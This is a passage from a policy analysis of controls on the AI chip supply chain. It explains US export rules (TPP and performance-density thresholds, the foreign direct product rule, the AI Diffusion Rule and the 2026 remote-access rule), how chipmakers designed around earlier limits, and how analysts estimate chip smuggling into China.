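| Data centres | Many; 5 owners hold 71% of AI compute | Host country | Days for existing sites, years for new ones | Moderate: sites also run other services | Easy to build elsewhere |
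| Rented compute | 3 firms with 63% of the cloud market | Host country, provider's home country | Days | Low if limited to large customers | Easy unless providers share checks |

**EUV and other equipment.** A country cut off from extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines would have to repeat work that took ASML 17 years and €6 billion, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the think tank IAPS. Its chipmakers could still use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, but with more steps and lower yields. Other chipmaking tools give more governments the power to block supply. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) names Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all American, and Tokyo Electron of Japan as leading makers. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* sets out a choice of controlling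 lithography alone, the other chokepoint tools, or all chipmaking equipment. Wider controls leave fewer gaps, but more exporters lose sales.

The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, shows how hard it can be to keep allies united. It would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China, putting up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026) reports that allies would have 150 days to align their controls, and that the Netherlands is resisting.

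High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has few suppliers, and restricting it would do little harm to anyone outside AI. The United States extended its country-wide controls on China to HBM in December 2024, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes. However, HBM stacks are small and easy to store, so a buyer who expects a ban can stockpile them.

**Foundry service.** A foundry receives the layout of every chip it makes, so it can refuse AI designs while still making phone processors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than 20 fabs that matter for AI chips. The Chinese foundry SMIC is a poor substitute for TSMC. Its 5 nm-class process costs an estimated 40–50% more than TSMC's and reportedly has about a third of the yield, according to Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*.

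**Finished chips and servers.** Sastry and colleagues estimate that data centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips in 2022, so a rule aimed at them affects few buyers. They are also small and valuable, which attracts smugglers. A liquid-cooled rack is harder to hide, but many firms can assemble one. Controls on servers are therefore most useful for recording where chips went.

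**Data centres and rented compute** are the only points where a government can quickly affect chips already in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that watching data centres may be enough for domestic rules, but favours tracking chips for agreements between rival states, which could build secret sites or spread training across several sites. A provider of rented compute can cut off one customer without affecting the others. Renting enough compute for 10²⁶ operations cost at least $100 million in early 2024, so a check at that level would have affected only large companies. A customer could try to avoid the check by dividing the work among several providers.

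### Why equipment controls take years and chip controls take months

A ban on selling a country new chipmaking machines cuts its chip production slowly, because it keeps the machines it already has. Suppose the country has 100 advanced machines and planned to add 25 a year. After a year without deliveries, its chip production is 20% below plan, and after four years it is 50% below. The stock of chips in use falls behind even more slowly. But if the same country imports 80% of its AI chips, a ban on selling it chips removes 80% of its new supply at once. A ban on servicing would act sooner than a ban on new machines, because existing machines need spare parts and regular maintenance.

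The right choice therefore depends partly on when advanced AI is likely to arrive. *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think* argues that if it arrives soon, it is already too late for policies on chip production. After a discussion with other researchers, the author added that export controls on the chips themselves would probably matter.

Controls on chips and on equipment can also conflict. Selling chips to a rival gives it more compute now, but may take customers from the rival's own chipmakers and leave them with less money to improve. In an invented example, a country makes one unit of computing power a year and could import four. With imports, its own production grows 30% a year. Without imports, it grows 60% a year because domestic firms win all the customers. A shortage of equipment, however, would keep that growth at 30%.

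| Policy | New supply, year 1 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Total, 7 years | Total, 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow chip imports | 5.0 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 45.6 | 55.9 |
| Ban chip imports only | 1.0 | 4.1 | 10.5 | 43.1 | 69.9 |
| Ban chip imports, restrict equipment | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 17.6 | 23.9 |

In this example, a chip ban on its own backfires, but not until the eighth year. If equipment controls also hold back the rival's domestic production, the ban keeps the rival behind throughout. The result depends on whether the rival's chipmakers lack customers or the means to make more chips.

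Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* recommends selling Chinese customers highly capable chips, though not the best, to reduce the incentive to improve domestic ones. Otherwise, it warns, AI systems outside China could also come to rely on Huawei. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* counters that China had made independence from foreign suppliers official policy before the controls that began in 2018. Even so, the controls may have made Chinese firms more willing to buy domestic chips.

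The production figures suggest that Chinese chipmakers lack the means to produce more. IAPS puts China's domestic output of AI chips in 2026 at only 1–2% of the American companies' output. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, generously assumes that Huawei will produce four million chips in 2027, and still finds that they would provide only 2% of Nvidia's computing power. If Chinese makers can already sell nearly everything they produce, imports take few customers from them.

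For the next few years, selling chips to China would therefore probably do more to increase its compute than to weaken its chip industry. Even an older American chip can add considerably to that compute. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* reports that the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C. The argument for sales would be stronger if Chinese fabs obtained enough equipment to produce more chips than the domestic market demands.

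### Denial, conditions, priorities and monitoring

The simplest way to use control over the supply chain is to deny supply. In 2019 the Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block sales of EUV machines to China, and IAPS considers controls of this kind the most effective, because the machines never reached the country. Once a government has blocked sales, though, it can no longer use the threat of blocking them as leverage.

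A government can instead attach conditions to a sale. In December 2025 the United States approved H200 exports to selected customers in China under a revenue-sharing arrangement. Gupta and Reddie see this as a drift from security to bargaining, and blame it on the lack of an agreed definition of the harm controls should prevent. A payment does not change how the buyer uses the chips. Conditions on use work better for rented compute, because the provider can still cut off access. Sastry and colleagues describe a rule that would require AI developers to submit audit results before renting enough chips for a large deployment.

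In a shortage, a government can also set priorities among buyers. The Defense Production Act lets the US government place orders that suppliers must fill first. Sastry and colleagues suggest that such orders could create a "compute reserve", in which the government would buy most leading AI chips at market prices, then sell or lease them to projects it approved. One drawback is that chips would lose value in storage, about 23% in a year if new chips become 30% more cost-effective annually. A much smaller existing scheme, the National AI Research Resource, provides computing to American researchers.

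Monitoring lets the government know who has the chips without taking them away. Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, required companies to report computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at their rated eight-bit speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Ansari regards it as proof that the government can administer such reporting. Several bills in Congress would require exported chips to verify their location. For factories, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes monitoring HBM production, logic die fabrication and packaging, along with EUV machines. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that inspectors could check whether a fab was making only authorised designs.

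### Should the supply chain stay concentrated?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett calls the concentration of the chip industry "a governance asset" because new chips are easy to track while they come from a few factories. Governments may one day decide that AI development is too dangerous to continue unrestrained, and they could enforce limits only if they knew where the chips were. If factories spread to many countries, tracking would become much harder, and the change would be difficult to reverse. Nobody can say in advance how much spread would be too much, so Barnett recommends acting early.

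At a minimum, he proposes allowing chipmaking equipment only into countries likely to accept future verification. He also wants governments to restrict small buyers' direct purchases of chips and promote cloud access instead, which would keep the chips in large, visible data centres.

Ansari estimates that on-chip monitoring would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even a programme started now would mature between about 2032 and 2034, which supports acting soon. But the supply chain's concentration can't keep restraint possible indefinitely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that controls on fabs weaken as the amount of compute considered dangerous falls, because simpler and smaller fabs then begin to matter. Barnett himself thinks governments would also need to restrict some AI research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

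The most practical objection is that a supply chain with one essential company can fail because of an earthquake, a fire or a war. Akimitsu calls this concentration a strategic vulnerability. He thinks the main danger is losing an input altogether rather than paying more for it, and he favours industrial policy to build alternatives.

The two aims conflict less if governments increase the number of factories without increasing the number of firms and governments that control them. TSMC's fabs in Arizona and Japan reduce the danger from a disaster in Taiwan, but they add no new company for a monitoring agency to deal with. Inspectors could probably cover 40 fabs almost as well as 20. A new supplier in a country that rejects inspections would weaken monitoring far more, even with only one fab.

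Concentration also gives suppliers power over prices. Akimitsu argues that antitrust authorities can do little about this because the most concentrated steps are under foreign or state control. But Barnett's argument doesn't require Nvidia to dominate chip design, since Nvidia's main rivals depend on the same factories.

The objection about political power is harder to answer. A government that can cut off dangerous projects can also cut off critics, rivals or whole countries. Gupta and Reddie also warn that rules based on compute give large technology companies more influence over what regulators treat as a risk. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that only 30 countries have public cloud regions with GPUs and that the United States has about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance. If small buyers could only rent, most countries would depend on American companies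 for AI. Gomes expects restrictions without supervised alternatives to push users towards smuggled chips and offshore providers, where regulators would see less.

Sastry and colleagues recommend that controls exempt small-scale computing, be reviewed at least once a year and give companies access to the courts. These safeguards fit equipment controls better than a general policy of steering small buyers to the cloud, because that policy by design affects the people the exemption should protect. They also describe an international registry of AI chips, which would give regulators much of the same information as the cloud policy while letting small buyers own their hardware.

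## Writing export rules for AI chips

A government that decides to control AI chips has to define which chips, buyers and uses the controls cover. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. In each rule, BIS describes an item, specifies when a seller needs a licence for it, and sets how officials treat applications. Under a presumption of denial they refuse nearly all applications, under a presumption of approval they grant nearly all, and under case-by-case review they judge each one separately.

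BIS has revised its chip rules repeatedly since October 2022, often because companies had found something that the previous version left out.

### The 2022 interconnect limit

The rule of October 2022 required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip reached two limits. One was 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic speed that BIS later named total processing performance. The other was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for exchanging data with other chips. The second limit made sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results. Nvidia's A100, its main AI chip at the time, reached both limits, with a score of 4,992 and 600 GB/s links.

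A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so a designer could avoid the requirement by lowering either one. Within about a month Nvidia was offering the A800, an A100 with links of 400 GB/s and the same arithmetic speed. In 2023 it made the H800 from the H100 in the same way.

Slower links between chips reduce training speed only modestly. Suppose each step of a training run takes eight seconds of arithmetic and two seconds of communication at the H100's 900 GB/s. At the H800's 400 GB/s, communication takes 4.5 seconds, so the step takes 12.5 seconds instead of ten, and the H800 trains at 80% of the H100's speed. Programmers can reduce the loss by letting chips calculate while they wait for data.

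BIS issued the 2022 rule without publishing a draft for comment. It later explained that even a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. But outside engineers reading a draft might have noticed the gap that let Nvidia sell the A800 in China.

### Total processing performance and performance density

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the interconnect limit. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

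TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each of these operations consists of a multiplication and an addition, so the formula counts it as two. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Many chips work at several bit lengths, and a chip's TPP is the highest value that any of them gives. The formula excludes the higher speeds that some data sheets give for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros.

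The H100 performs about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the limit of 4,800.

A limit on TPP alone would have invited designers to sell smaller chips in larger numbers. BIS therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area.

The area, in square millimetres, covers all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, roughly the 16 nm generation and newer. The H100's die measures 814 mm², so its performance density is 19.4. If Nvidia cut the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, but the density would still be 19.4 and the rule would still apply.

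| TPP of a data centre chip | Density at which the 2023 limits no longer apply |
|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | Any |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | Under 3.2 |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | Under 1.6 |
| 4,800 or more | None |

For some chips slightly above these limits, a seller could notify BIS and wait 25 days to see if it objected, instead of applying for a licence. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as most gaming graphics cards, are exempt below a TPP of 4,800.

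Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It uses the H100's die with much of the circuitry switched off, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just under the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2. Nvidia could hardly have raised the TPP much further with a single die. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more would need over 1,500 mm² of silicon to keep its density below 1.6, and lithography machines can't print a die much larger than 850 mm².

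| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links between chips | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s |

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is faster, so it can run a model faster for a single user. If a chip must read 70 GB of parameters for every token, an H100 can produce at most 48 tokens per second and an H20 at most 57. The H100 is faster when serving many users at once, because the chip then does much more arithmetic each time it reads the parameters. The 2023 rule therefore limited training far more than it limited running finished models.

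Some companies had complained that only a few specialists could understand the 2022 rule, and that others would cancel legitimate sales out of caution. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations. It also extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to dozens of other countries. Licence applications for buyers in those countries had a presumption of approval unless the buyer's headquarters or parent company was in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

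BIS made that change partly because Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It asked cloud companies how it should regulate the rental of computing power, but did not restrict rentals until 2026.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

An H100 may go from a TSMC factory in Taiwan to a server maker elsewhere in Asia without ever entering the United States. US law can still apply to it under the foreign direct product rule, which covers some foreign goods made with American technology. For AI chips it involves three questions:

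1. Did the maker use specified American technology or software, or a factory whose essential equipment depends on it?
2. Does the chip exceed the limits on TPP or performance density?
3. Is it going to a destination or buyer that the rule covers?

If all three answers are yes, US export law applies, whatever the seller's nationality. For advanced chips, the first answer is almost always yes, because designers use American software and TSMC's fabs contain American machines. US officials can't inspect a Taiwanese fab at will, but they can threaten to cut off its American machines, parts and software, which TSMC could not replace.

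The United States used the rule on a large scale against Huawei in 2020 and wrote a version for AI chips in 2022. That version now covers chips bound for any country, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS can therefore add a licence requirement for a particular country or use without first establishing that US law applies to the chip, though not every sale needs a licence.

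The United States has tried to get its allies to write matching export rules for chipmaking machines. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced DUV machines that September. The United States also claimed authority over two older ASML models because they contained American parts. A year later, the Dutch government took over licensing for those machines.

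The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended US export controls to more chipmaking equipment made abroad with American parts or technology, but exempted Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries. This encourages allies to write similar controls themselves, since otherwise the United States may decide what their companies can export. The approach works only while foreign equipment makers need American parts and technology, and it gives them a reason to find substitutes.

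### HBM, foundries and the AI Diffusion Rule

The same rule introduced controls on HBM in December 2024. It covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the type in the H100, provides 819 GB/s from about 121 mm², a density of 6.8. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to the memory that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea.

The HBM control doesn't cover memory already packaged with a processor. The packaged chip has to meet the limits for processors instead. Huawei could no longer buy HBM stacks for its chips, but a Chinese cloud company could still buy H20s, which each contain 96 GB of HBM.

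BIS also had to address the risk that Chinese designers might order chips through another company. In October 2024 investigators found dies made by TSMC in a Huawei AI processor, although TSMC was not allowed to supply Huawei. A foundry can see a chip's layout, but it normally relies on the customer to say what the chip is for and how fast it will be.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) refined a new presumption about such orders. A foundry must treat any logic chip made with a 16 nm or newer process as a controlled AI chip unless an exception applies. One exception covers chips whose designer is on an approved list or meets the conditions for authorisation. Another covers chips whose finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors, as estimated by the foundry or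 an approved packaging company from the size of the dies. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a leading phone processor has about 20 billion, so the test separates them without relying on the customer's figures.

That same week the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its most ambitious rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely, and countries under US arms embargoes could buy practically none. Every other country was limited to 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, although approved data centre companies could build more under separate limits. Each buyer could also order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, outside its country's limit.

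The AI Diffusion Rule was the only one of these rules to limit most countries' total computing power. It would have made it harder for a Chinese company to accumulate many chips through buyers in different countries. But it also restricted friendly countries such as Poland, Switzerland and India, which had no guarantee that the United States would later raise their limits. The rule also placed export controls on the weights, or learned parameters, of the most advanced closed AI models.

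According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), companies generally had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. Two days before that, BIS announced it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision to protests from industry and US partners, and notes that for the next 18 months companies could not be sure which parts still applied. BIS formally repealed most of the rule in November 2026.

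The government also dropped its control on model weights, but it had already restricted models by other means. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before offering its two most advanced models to any foreign person (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

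### From a ban on the H20 to sales of the H200

In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth. This closed the gap that the 2023 rule had left for chips with slow arithmetic and fast memory. A letter takes effect immediately and requires no public comment, but the government can withdraw it just as quickly. By July the government was promising Nvidia licences for the H20. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from such sales.

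That December, President Trump went further by approving sales of the H200 and raising the government's share to 25%. The H200 has 6.7 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. Three years earlier, the United States had stopped sales of the A100, which is less than a third as fast as the H200.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned that approval into a rule in January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. These limits are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

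Applicants must meet several conditions, one of which limits the total computing power of a chip model's shipments to China to 50% of what American customers have received of that model since its launch. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could receive up to 500,000. Because the limit counts all past American sales, it is generous for a model that sold well in its first years. It also applies to each model separately, so a second eligible chip would have its own allowance.

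The seller must also certify that its exports won't delay any American order for its advanced chips or take foundry capacity from chips for American users. During a shortage, that is hard to promise for newly made chips but easier for H200s already in a warehouse. The certification doesn't mention memory, the main bottleneck of 2025, but a seller would still break the promise about delays if it used HBM for H200s and American orders for newer chips were late as a result.

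Before each shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips to confirm their performance. The Chinese buyer must keep out military users, and the seller must give BIS a list of the buyer's intended remote customers in China and seven other countries. BIS expected the policy to add about 100 licence applications a year.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the US on their way to China. When they enter the US, the government can collect its 25% through a tariff it introduced the same month. The licensing rule doesn't mention a share of revenue. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control statute forbids fees for licence applications, so a direct payment for a licence could be challenged in court.

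The revenue share does little for security. A higher price might deter some customers, but the government would also give up revenue whenever it refused a licence. The limits on volume and users are better suited to the stated purpose, if BIS can check them.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

A Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could still rent one in Malaysia. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A new rule restricting such rentals took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

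A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world and to foreign subsidiaries of those companies. To find how many chips reach the threshold, divide 12,000,000 by the TPP of one chip:

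| Chip | TPP | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| A newer chip | 40,000 | 300 |

This is a low threshold. At 2 kilowatts each, 300 of the newer chips would need only 0.6 megawatts, a small part of a large data centre's power. A developer with 758 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would need almost four months to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The reporting requirement in the 2023 executive order applied only to clusters at least about 66 times as large.

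The threshold applies to the computing power a data centre provides to restricted companies, so a site with 50,000 chips can stay below it by renting only a few hundred to those companies. Sites count together if they are "linked", which Morrison Foerster describes as sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data as one system. Two linked sites that each rented 500 H100s to Chinese companies would exceed the threshold. The law firm suggests that operators consider separating the chips that serve these customers from the rest.

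Legally, the rule still controls chips and not the rental service. BIS has not declared remote access to be an export, so Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old exemption without fully overturning it. But the control still applies to a chip after its first sale. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later offered them to a Chinese company, the change of use could require a licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the control either, because the usual *de minimis* exemption for many foreign products with only a small share of American content doesn't apply here.

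Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they risk restrictions on future exports. The rule also contains claims about whether earlier data centre deals with Chinese users were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable. An operator could therefore face questions about contracts it signed when it believed the law did not cover remote access.

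The second main part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips will be diverted (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Buyers with a US headquarters or parent company don't need this licence as long as the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to Stan (2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

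An American cloud company can therefore open a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The distinction has a security purpose, because BIS has more power over American companies, but it also gives those companies a commercial advantage. The limit on rentals to Chinese customers still applies to them.

The rule exempts recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies commonly use to choose what to show people. Compliance may be hard to check because the same chips can also train language models. The rule also tightens the 2025 presumption for foundries. Designers without approval now have fewer ways to show that their chips are not AI chips, depending on where the designers or their parent companies are based.

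The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, rather than the bureau itself. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen. The Commerce Department also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements.

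### Bills in Congress

BIS can change its rules without a vote in Congress, and several bills would limit that freedom. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before Chinese ones. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final law that December. The certification about American orders in the January 2026 rule serves a similar purpose.

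In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with large arms sales. The full House passed the Remote Access Security Act that month. It would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to chips, so the agency would no longer have to regulate chip rentals through its controls on exports and transfers.

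The defence bill is again a possible route for chip controls, because Congress passes one every year. As of 3 December 2026, lawmakers were considering adding stricter controls to this year's bill and seeking President Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any separate chip bill that has not become law by then will have to be reintroduced.

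### Performance or quantity

A limit on each chip's performance is the easiest to apply, since an exporter needs little more than a data sheet and the die size. But it doesn't limit total computing power. A buyer can match the arithmetic speed of one H100 with 6.7 H20s, but would pay more for electricity and networking.

This is wasteful when components are scarce. Those 6.7 H20s contain about 640 GB of HBM, eight times as much as the H100, and 6.7 full-size dies. Three H20s use as much HBM as one B300, which has more than five times their combined arithmetic speed. If the chip industry is short of memory, every slowed-down chip it makes for China reduces the computing power available worldwide. A government might welcome that if it wants to slow AI everywhere, but it should not if it wants to help its own developers.

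Limits on quantity correspond more closely to what a developer can do, but they require someone to track the total. The November 2026 rule applies its threshold to each data centre or group of linked data centres. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unconnected providers, 14,000 in total, without any provider reaching the threshold. The company would struggle to train one large model across them, but it could use them to serve customers or run many small experiments. To prevent this, providers would have to list their customers in a shared register.

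### Buyer or place

Customs officers can enforce a rule based on destination at the border, but such a rule misses foreign subsidiaries and remote users. A rule based on the buyer can cover both, though it depends on knowing who owns each company. If a Chinese founder moves a firm's headquarters and parent company to another country, a test based on headquarters may not cover the firm. The November rule therefore uses both approaches. It limits certain users worldwide and requires licences for exports to five countries where officials think diversion is likely.

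Buyer rules work best when the seller has few buyers and knows them well. Anthropic had too many users to sort by nationality at short notice. But a data centre that rents out hundreds of advanced chips at a time usually has a contract with each customer and can ask for ownership records.

Another option is to approve buyers in advance. In 2024 BIS extended its validated end-user programme to data centres, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes. A data centre that meets the security requirements can then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. This reduces paperwork and gives operators a reason to improve their security, but officials have to keep checking that approved sites meet the requirements.

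### Fixed or moving thresholds

A fixed limit becomes stricter relative to the best chips as they improve. The TPP limit of 4,800 was slightly below the A100's TPP in 2022, while a new chip's TPP of 40,000 is more than eight times the limit. The rental threshold will also affect increasingly small customers. If AI chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, 12,000,000 TPP will cost about a quarter as much in five years.

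Better algorithms work in the opposite direction. If they improve threefold each year, which is Barnett's lower estimate, then five years from now chips totaling 12,000,000 TPP could do the work that about 184,000 H100s do today. The same threshold would by then burden many more ordinary businesses and still allow far more capable AI.

BIS has also used moving limits. Under the foundry rule, the transistor limit for chips without HBM rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, so that ordinary processors can gain transistors without coming under the controls. China's allowance of H200s rises with American purchases of the same chip.

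Whether a limit should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If the United States wants to stay ahead of China, it can let the limit rise as its own computing power grows. If it wants to keep a dangerous ability out of reach, the limit has to fall as algorithms improve, and eventually it would cover computers that many ordinary companies own. The January 2026 rule is meant to maintain American "technological superiority", while the November rule is meant to hinder Chinese companies from training advanced models. Neither includes an estimate of how much computing power would defeat its purpose, which makes it hard to judge whether 21,000 or 12,000,000 is the right limit.

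## Enforcing the rules against smuggling and diversion

BIS has no routine way to see where an AI chip goes after its first sale. It relies on paperwork, on what exporters know about their customers, and on investigations that often begin after the chips have moved. *Diversion* means moving a controlled chip to a user or place that its licence doesn't cover.

### How chips reach barred users

In many known cases, a company buys chips for a third country where the sale is legal, and the chips are later resold to China. The research group C4ADS (2026) used trade records to identify 50 such shipments of Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth only about $13.4 million in total.

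A front company hides the real buyer. It may have an office and a plausible business, so the seller has to find out who owns it and whether it could use the chips it orders. Once the chips are in China, dealers can sell them fairly openly, because Chinese law doesn't forbid it. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports that even buyers on US blacklists leave public records of their purchases. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026.

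A barred company can also order new chips from a foundry through another designer, and only the foundry could notice.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock at the time and a third of China's. Smuggling on this scale is hard to see in world sales figures, since Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

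Epoch AI combined two estimates. One starts with indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Some allegations may be wrong, and many cases never come to light, so

total smuggled ≈ alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected.

Most of the alleged total comes from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro (141,000 H100-equivalents) and one involving the cloud company Megaspeed (111,000). Counting three quarters of the first, half of the second and all the smaller cases gives about 190,000. Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which reduces this to 152,000. The total would be about 610,000 if investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, 190,000 if they detect 80%, and 1.5 million if they detect 10%. Epoch AI's full simulation gives similar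 results, with a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The result depends heavily on the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI bases its central estimate of 25% partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The other estimate starts with dealers inside China. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Its central figures for 2024 are about 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total, but its range for annual sales per dealer runs from about 200 to 12,000 chips. For the whole period through 2025, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

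The think tank CNAS (2025) developed the dealer method to estimate the amount of smuggling in 2024. It also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. The table gives the central figures that Epoch AI uses to compare the three estimates.

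| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, total through 2025 | H100-equivalents, total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | Not covered | Not covered |
| ChinaTalk | Uses CNAS figure | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47% higher in computing power. The gap is larger in computing power mostly because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more H100s and fewer A100s in 2024, and that about half the chips they moved in 2025 were from the newer Blackwell family. The three estimates also share assumptions, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

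Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion gap consisted of servers like those in the Supermicro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggling may not explain the whole gap, since countries can record the value and origin of goods differently and not every server contains a controlled chip. But the estimate covers only one route, so it is consistent with a total of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents across all routes.

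### What is proved, charged and alleged

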